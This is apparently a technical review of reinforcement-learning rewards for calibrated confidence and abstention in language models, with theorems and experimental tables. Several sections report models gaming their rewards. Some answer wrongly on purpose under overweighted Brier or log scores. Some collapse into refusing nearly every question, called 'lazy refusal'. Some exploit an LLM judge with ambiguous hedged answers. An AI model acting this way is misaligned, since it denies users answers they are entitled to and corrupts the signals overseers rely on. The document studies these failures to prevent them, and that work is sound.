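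### When a wrong answer earns more

A developer who wants better calibration might give the Brier score more weight. With a weight of 2, the reward becomes 1[correct] − 2(q − 1[correct])². Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, and the expected reward is then

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 0.5. A model that writes "Unknown" and states 0% confidence gets a reward of exactly 0, so it does better on these questions by giving up than by trying. At p = 0.3, for example, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12. With a weight of 1, it would be 0.09.

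Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking: the model answers wrongly on purpose because it can be well calibrated about a wrong answer. To find out which rewards prevent it, they consider any pair of functions f(q) and g(q), where f(q) is the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q and g(q) is the reward for a wrong one. They want the pair to have three properties:

- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
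- For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model states p.
- When the model is honest, a higher chance of being right never lowers its expected reward.

Their Theorem 1 states that a pair of smooth functions has all three properties for every confidence between 0 and 1 if and only if it meets these conditions:

1. f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q for every q.
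2. This shared ratio is never positive.
3. As q approaches 0, f(q) is at least as large as g(q).

Honesty requires the expected reward, pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), to peak at q = p, so its derivative there must be zero. This gives pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0, which rearranges to the first condition. Since q − 1 is negative and q is positive, the second condition means that f never falls and g never rises.

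The third condition prevents deliberate errors. An honest model with probability p of being right has an expected score of pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). When the first condition holds, the derivative of this expression is f(p) − g(p). Being right more often therefore raises the expected score as long as a right answer scores higher than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence, so checking the condition there is enough.

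For a Brier score with weight k, the shared ratio is −2k. At zero confidence, a right answer gets 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so the third condition holds only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that meets this condition.

A plain 0/1 reward also meets all three conditions. Its shared ratio is 0, so it never favors a wrong answer, but the model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states. If the ratio is negative throughout, only the honest confidence is optimal. Damani and colleagues' proof covers a fixed reward for correctness plus a scoring rule, and the result extends it to rewards for correctness that vary with confidence. Tan and colleagues also prove that rules for crediting abstention lead to the same family of rewards.

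### Whether models learn to give up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on two mathematics datasets (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA in which they removed paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of the questions. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy of each model after training.

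| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, both paragraphs | Modified HotpotQA, one paragraph | Modified HotpotQA, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
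| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on the Brier score alone made accuracy collapse on every dataset. When the score had a weight of 2 and was combined with a reward for correctness, the model stopped solving DeepMath problems. On the modified HotpotQA, it gave about a sixth fewer right answers than a model trained only on correctness when both paragraphs were present, and fewer than half as many when neither was. The formula predicts the larger loss when both paragraphs are missing, because p is lowest on those questions.

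Two other models behaved similarly on the modified HotpotQA. On questions with neither paragraph, Qwen3-4B abstained 53% of the time after training with a weight of 2, compared with 6% after training on correctness only. For Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, the figures were 67% and 0.3%. A separate language model judged which responses were abstentions.

But an incentive to give up doesn't always change what the model does. On BigMath, a weight of 2 did no visible harm, even on the hardest third of problems (31.9% accuracy, against 32.3% with correctness only). Qwen3-4B didn't give up on DeepMath either. The threshold of p = 0.5 can't fully explain the difference between BigMath and DeepMath, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started far below it on both, solving 25% of BigMath problems and 16% of DeepMath problems before reinforcement learning.

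Tan and colleagues do not establish when models learn the strategy, so a successful run on one dataset is weak evidence that a reward is safe on another. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it may rise during training even as the model gives up on its hardest questions.

### Logarithmic scores

The logarithmic score, which Bereket and Leskovec used as their reward, gives log q for a right answer stated with confidence q and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier score, it has no limit on the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains models with a clipped version, which caps the penalty. Damani and colleagues say that this method optimizes only calibration and that the paper's experiments don't involve reasoning tasks.

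The unclipped score is still unsafe with an added reward for correctness. As the stated confidence q approaches 0, log q falls without limit, so a right answer given with low enough confidence scores lower than a wrong one, however large the fixed reward is. With a reward of 1 for correctness, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues built a task to test this. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was never right, and state a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model answered "−1" nearly every time and had an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

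On real questions, the results conflict. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, the model kept an accuracy of 59.5% with an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR. When Tan and colleagues used the same reward on their similar modified dataset, accuracy on questions with both paragraphs fell to 20.2%. Tan and colleagues' model had 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and Damani and colleagues suspect that model size matters, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

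A small weight avoids the problem. With a weight of about 0.19, giving up earns more reward only when confidence is below 1/203, which is just under the lowest value Tan and colleagues' scale allowed, 1/202. On all four datasets, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that from training on correctness alone. The choice between the two scoring rules therefore matters less than whether the reward for correctness is large enough to discourage giving up at every confidence level the model can state.

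### Small rewards on hard questions

Even when a model never gains by giving up, its incentive to improve on hard questions can be weak. Under RLCR, an honest model's expected reward is p², which has a slope of 2p. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a 0/1 reward, either improvement would add 0.10. These figures follow from the reward formula alone. They don't show that models trained with RLCR learn less from hard questions, since the size of each update also depends on the algorithm and its settings.

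Experiments by Tan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. The researchers designed a range of rewards that all meet the conditions of Theorem 1 but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier score is in the middle of this range because its penalty for misstated confidence, (q − p)², is the same in both directions. If p is 0.5, stating either 70% or 30% gives a penalty of 0.04.

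The reward at the underconfident end is one that other researchers had proposed, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. When p is 0.5, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055 and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, so a model unsure of its own accuracy does better to err on the low side. The reward at the other end is for correctness only and penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Two families of rewards, named Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, lie between these ends and the Brier score. A larger k moves the reward further from the Brier score.

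The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The second column, calculated from Tan and colleagues' formulas, gives the slope of an honest model's expected reward at p = 0.1. The overconfidence columns give average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so negative figures mean underconfidence.

| Reward | Slope at p = 0.1 | BigMath accuracy | BigMath overconfidence | DeepMath accuracy | DeepMath overconfidence |
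|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 67.4% | 31.7 | 42.4% | 56.8 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 67.0% | 18.3 | 42.0% | 8.2 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 66.9% | 3.8 | 42.9% | 1.4 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 66.8% | 2.4 | 40.6% | −0.8 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 67.7% | −4.2 | 39.2% | −3.6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 66.8% | 0.5 | 26.4% | −2.7 |

Overconfidence falls roughly as the spectrum predicts, and most of the drop occurs before the spectrum reaches the Brier score. Accuracy barely changes on BigMath, but on the harder DeepMath problems it drops towards the underconfident end of the spectrum, where the slope is smallest. The model gave over a third fewer right answers under the hybrid reward, even though that reward never makes it advantageous to answer wrongly.

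A weak incentive on hard questions would explain this pattern, but no experiment has tested this by changing only the slope. Tan and colleagues instead suggest that, because the model is overconfident at the start of training, rewards that punish overconfidence favour its low-confidence responses. Those are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. Accuracy also rose more slowly with these rewards, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

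There are similar signs for RLCR itself. Before training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 27% of the questions with neither paragraph. This rate barely changed after training with the RLCR reward (25%) but fell to 6% after training on correctness only. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these questions was lower with RLCR (18.9% against 21.3%), while Gemma 4 E2B's was higher (21.0% against 16.9%).

A model with average overconfidence near zero can also be overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. After training with the RLCR reward on BigMath, the model was 9 points underconfident on the easiest third of the problems and 19 points overconfident on the hardest third. Training on correctness alone left it 66 points overconfident on the hardest third. A scoring rule can teach a model to use the information it has about its chances of being right, but this model couldn't fully tell easy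 problems from hard ones.

Training can also fail to bring stated confidence in line with accuracy. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs with the RLCR reward on the modified HotpotQA, average confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one response, the model wrote that its answer came directly from one of the sources, then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. It had probably misread the scale as 0 to 10. The same thing happened in runs with two other rewards, but not in most of the reruns from the same starting model. Tan and colleagues used the reruns for their results.

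## The case for crediting abstention

RLCR requires a confidence score with every answer. A simpler option is to let the model say "I don't know" and reward that more than a wrong answer. Advocates argue that models guess because a wrong answer is scored no worse than abstaining, so penalizing errors should stop the guessing. The right penalty is easy to calculate, but models trained with it often abstain too much, and some end up abstaining on every question.

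### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They report that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the other 52%. The first model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If one point were subtracted for each error, the average scores would be −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

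Their alternative starts from a threshold t, the lowest chance of being right at which an answer is worth giving. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p > t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

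Kalai and colleagues propose this scheme for tests. The prompt would state the penalty, because the right threshold depends on the use. They tried it on SimpleQA with four models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty doesn't help enough if a model overestimates its chances of being right, which is a reason to train with the penalty as well.

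### From thresholds to scoring rules

A model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that combining all the thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence. Suppose the model always answers and states confidence q. A program then applies the scheme at every threshold between 0 and 1, treating the model as having answered where t is below q and abstained where t is above q. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the total rewards are

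- f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt for a right answer, and
- g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

An honest q leads to the best choice at every threshold, so no other value of q can have a higher expected total. Theorem 2 of the paper states that for any continuous, non-negative weights that keep f finite, the resulting reward also never favours a deliberate error.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels in the second integral. The rewards become

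f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q²,

which is exactly the RLCR reward. These weights add up to 1, so RLCR is a weighted average of abstention schemes in which high thresholds count for less. Equal weights, w(t) = 1, give f(q) = q and g(q) = q + log(1 − q). This is the Brier-log hybrid, the reward that cost Tan and colleagues' model over a third of its right answers on DeepMath. It penalizes overconfidence more heavily because the highest thresholds, with their very large penalties, count as much as the others.

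Putting nearly all the weight on one threshold gives the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, so the two proposals have the same mathematical basis. They differ in training. Under RLCR the model always answers and always gets feedback on whether the answer was right, while a model that abstains gets no such feedback.

### Training with three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO to train models with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer and both get −1, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that group. With rewards of 0 and −1, subtracting the average of −0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives the abstention an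 advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

The training questions came from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| 1 if right, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
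| 1, 0 and −1 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

Compared with the two-level reward, TruthRL halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by 3.7 percentage points. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-level reward nearly always gave a wrong answer. The drop in right answers was larger on average across CRAG and three other datasets, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

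Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > r, so the threshold for p is (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, but probably not cautious enough. At a threshold of 0.75, 76% of its answers were right. If it had given only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right, its accuracy should have been well above 75%, unless nearly all of those answers had a chance only slightly above 75%.

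The same adjustment can have a far larger effect on a weaker model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, again with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested the models on only about 100 questions, so the figures are rough.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
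|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 47% of these questions right and Qwen 68%. A model that can't predict which questions it will get right should answer all of them when the threshold is below its average accuracy, and none when the threshold is above it. Granite came close to this, so its refusals may have been the best policy for a model that predicts its own errors poorly.

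Training can also fail to produce any abstention. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%, down from 46% before any training.

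### How training collapses into refusal

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call one route to excessive refusal the "abstention trap". They used TruthRL's rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and examined the responses in groups of eight. Among the groups that affected how often the model abstained, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers.

In a group with abstentions and wrong answers but no right answer, abstaining always has a positive advantage. Making the credit for abstaining smaller doesn't reduce that advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. Favoring abstention is appropriate if the model can't answer the question, but a group can also lack a right answer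 by chance. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets all eight attempts wrong 17% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' worst run, the model soon abstained on every question. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so the model stopped learning.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that collapse can happen without GRPO's division. Suppose 70% of a model's questions are hard, with a 20% chance of a correct answer, and the rest are easy, with a 90% chance. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, the model's average reward is −0.18 if it answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing and 0.24 if it answers only the easy questions. Lowering its overall tendency to answer raises the reward from −0.18 to 0, but also stops it from answering the easy questions.

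Getting those answers back is hard. Let π be the probability that the model attempts an answer. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the training signal on the log-odds of answering is

π(1 − π) × [expected reward for answering − β × change in log-odds].

The second term in the brackets comes from the penalty for drifting away from the starting model and should pull π back up. But the factor outside the brackets multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.001 when π is 0.001, so the reward and the penalty both have less effect on π as the model stops answering. Meanwhile the average reward climbs towards 0, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(training time). Che and colleagues call this the collapse law.

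The proof requires that answering every question has a negative average reward, that abstaining is a separate action, and that the questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers. If each question had its own parameter, training on the hard questions couldn't make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

To test the mechanism, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, using RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run where they removed the reward signal from the hard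 questions. All three repetitions gave the same result. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. When a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, even if the developer chose a penalty of 3 to set the threshold at 0.75. TruthRL avoids this problem because its penalty of 1 already sets the threshold at 0.5.

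Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL also avoided collapse because its training questions were easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Results from three of the studies, all of which used GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, fit this explanation. The table orders them by how hard the questions were for the model, easiest first.

| Study | Model and questions | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Abstained after |
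|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medical | 65.4% | 27.3% | 55.7% | 16% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 49.0% | 38.4% | 50.4% | 32% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 48.8% | 43.5% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues | Granite-3.3-2B, medical | 44.8% | 48.6% | 15.0% | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 40.1% | 44.5% | 38.7% | 45% |
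| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7% | 55.3% | 34.9% | 54% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 30.6% | 48.1% | 24.9% | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0% | 44.5% | 11.9% | 83% |

After training, models that had been right more often than wrong abstained on 16–32% of questions, and the others abstained on 45–83%. Abstaining more on harder questions is reasonable, so the loss of correct answers is better evidence of a problem. Granite lost two thirds of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost half on Natural Questions, but Llama-3.1-8B lost few.

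### Adjusting the credit to the question

If a fixed credit makes models give up too easily, one remedy is to credit abstention only on questions the model can't answer. KARL uses the eight responses that GRPO already samples for each question to estimate whether the model can answer it. Right answers get 1 and wrong answers get −1. Abstaining gets 1 if none of the eight responses is right, and −1 otherwise.

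Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a plain 0/1 reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
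| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers than the model trained with the fixed credit, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. It still gave far fewer right answers than the model trained with a 0/1 reward. The mixture of rewards in the first stage also matters, because when that stage used only 0/1 rewards, the model stopped abstaining and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back.

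With KARL, developers also can't choose the confidence level at which the model learns to answer. Suppose seven of eight responses attempt an answer, and each attempt has probability p of being correct. For the eighth response, abstaining is rewarded only if all seven are wrong, so attempting has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, or above about 0.2. If only three of the others attempt an answer, the threshold is about 0.32. These figures ignore GRPO's rescaling, but they show that the threshold depends on how many other responses attempt an answer.

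The method needs enough samples to find a right answer if the model can produce one. With groups of four samples, Llama's share of right answers fell to 32.2%, while groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight. The method also needs hard questions. When Gao and colleagues trained the model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

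*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the group's success rate differently. After GRPO's rescaling, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. Changing the reward instead would also change the group's average, which would weaken the signal for right answers on hard questions. The gains were small. In single training runs, TIAR beat the fixed credit on 17 of 31 test sets. When a group has no right answers, the adjustment adds 1 to the advantage of each abstention, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

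### Search agents

Models are even more prone to refuse when answering takes several steps. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia before answering questions that require combining several facts. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a credit r, so refusing should earn more on average only when the chance of being right is below r. With a credit of just 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of the questions, even though the same training with no credit produced an agent that was right 49.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than searching.

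To fix this, they set the credit separately for each question. Before training with the credit, they run a version of the agent that never abstains and estimate its success rate p on every training question, raising any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. The basic credit is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the credit is 0.37 for a question the agent gets right 10% of the time and 0.13 for one it gets right half the time. At this setting, answering and refusing have the same expected reward when p is about 0.25. During training, the credit falls if the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply and rises if it refuses less often.

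The table compares the two approaches. "Prepared" agents first learned from 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model.

| Agent | Credit for refusing | Right | Refused | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Unprepared | Fixed, 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Unprepared | Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
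| Prepared | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Prepared | Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Prepared | Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Setting the credit separately for each question prevented the collapse in unprepared agents. A fixed credit already worked for prepared agents, but the adjustment raised their share of right answers by 4.1 percentage points and left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the estimates for each question from that of the correction for excess refusals. The method also requires an extra round of sampling on the whole training set, and developers still have to find a suitable γ by trial and error.

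### Abstaining only after training

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Developers can then change the threshold without retraining.

The reward is α times correctness, minus the Brier score. RLCR uses α = 1. Che and colleagues recommend a larger α, which strengthens RLCR's weak incentive to improve accuracy on hard questions. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is α − 1 + 2p. At p = 0.1, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the slope from 0.2 to 1.2.

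With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of answers above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The researchers used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether the fix works for confidence the model states in words. They also tested only Qwen2.5 models, on mixtures of questions chosen to satisfy the conditions for collapse.

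This repair doesn't depend on estimating a success rate from repeated samples, but like the others it needs a reliable correctness label. KARL is especially sensitive to labeling mistakes because one accepted answer changes the reward for the whole group. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one in a group of eight wrong answers. KARL would then penalize abstaining on a question the model can't answer. The same error rate would raise the success rate that Zhang and colleagues estimate for such a question from 0 to only about 5%.

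In most of these experiments, the label came from another language model, because a list of reference answers rarely includes every valid wording. Gao and colleagues found that when this judge also decided what counted as abstaining, models learned to exploit it by writing ambiguous responses, which it could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed list of phrases to detect abstentions and sent only the remaining responses to the judge. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a judge that gives credit for hedging would also distort the scoring rule in their fix.

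## The case for correcting the reward model or the preference data

Scoring rules and abstention credits require knowing whether an answer is correct. Most preference data doesn't record this, and a request such as "write a cover letter" may have no correct answer. A third approach keeps the preference labels. Its advocates attribute overconfidence to reward models' bias towards high stated confidence, so they correct the reward model, the reward it produces or the preference pairs.

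Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contains an expression of uncertainty. The paper's debiasing method reduced this penalty in every model tested. However, where a reward model could already identify the right answer, it still scored direct answers above uncertain ones after debiasing.

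### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues call their first remedy PPO-M, short for PPO with calibrated reward modelling. It has three steps:

1. Take a preference pair, add an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and make four versions: the chosen response with a high score and with a low one, and the rejected response with a high score and with a low one. The scores are random.
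2. Train an existing reward model further on these versions.
3. Run ordinary PPO with the retrained reward model.

The loss in the second step has two terms:

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

The first term falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on the chosen response, and the second falls when it scores low confidence above high confidence on the rejected one. If the reward model adds 1 point for high confidence to both responses, the loss is 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63, compared with 1.39 when confidence doesn't affect the score. Adding 1 point for low confidence to both also gives 1.63, so the loss can fall below 1.39 only if confidence affects the scores of chosen and rejected responses differently.

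The method needs no correctness labels, but it works best when the rejected response is wrong. In some mathematics pairs, both responses reach the same answer by different routes, and training the reward model to prefer low confidence on the rejected one would be misleading. Where a dataset provided quality scores, Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. They aimed for about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve datasets.

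They then repeated their RewardBench comparisons on the reward model they used to train Llama3-8B. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Comparison | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response beats rejected, no confidence scores | 83% | 82% |
| High confidence beats low, same chosen response | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence beats low, same rejected response | 94% | 38% |
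| Chosen response with low confidence beats rejected with high | 48% | 69% |

Retraining removed the reward model's general preference for high confidence without harming its ability to rank responses. But the model learned only a little about which responses deserve high confidence. If a preference for high confidence counts as a prediction that the response was the chosen one, the retrained model is right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task is hard because the model must judge each response without seeing the alternative.

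Even a perfectly trained reward model of this kind wouldn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a share c of all responses of a certain type are chosen. The loss is lowest when high confidence adds log(c/(1 − c)) points to the reward, which is 1.39 for c = 0.8 and −1.39 for c = 0.2. The language model then earns the most reward by stating high confidence whenever c is above 0.5 and low confidence otherwise. Nothing in the loss favors stating 80% over 100% when c is 0.8. The share c also isn't the same as accuracy, because half the responses in the data are rejected however many are correct.

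### Adjusting the reward during training

The second remedy, PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation), leaves the reward model alone. When a response includes a confidence score, a program removes the score before the reward model reads the response, so the bias has nothing to act on. The reward model gives the bare answer a reward r̂, and the program then adjusts it:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

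Here, s is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is 2 in the main experiments. Δ is a running average of recent rewards, with 10% weight on the latest batch's average and 90% on the previous value. An answer that scores above Δ counts as good, so high confidence raises its reward, while high confidence lowers the reward of an answer that scores below Δ. The table shows the rewards when Δ is 1.

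| Reward for the bare answer | Confidence 0% | Confidence 50% | Confidence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

With w = 2, the formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ). Stating a confidence is therefore like choosing how much to bet that the answer will score above average. Betting 0 guarantees the average reward, and betting 1 doubles the gain or loss relative to the average.

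This reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring −1. The expected reward is 1 + 0.8s, which is highest at 100% confidence, whereas RLCR's reward would be highest at 60%. The weight w also has a limit, as in RLCR. At 0% confidence, a better answer gets the same reward as a worse one if w = 2, and a lower reward if w is larger.

The comparison with Δ can also mislead because preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. An answer's score can therefore exceed Δ just because its prompt tends to get high scores. PPO-M avoids this problem because its loss compares versions of the same response.

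Δ also has to be updated during training. When Leng and colleagues fixed it at its initial value, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, compared with 0.046 for the running average. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy and ECE with the fixed Δ added up to exactly 1, which means that the model stated full confidence in every answer. This is probably because rewards rise during training, so most answers eventually exceed a fixed threshold. A running average prevents this by always treating some answers as below average. It would do so even if the model were nearly always right, because it measures relative quality, not the share of correct answers.

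### Lower confidence or better discrimination

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their control used the same prompts as PPO-M but kept the old reward model. With plain PPO, they never asked the model for its confidence during training. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE.

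| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| Control with the old reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

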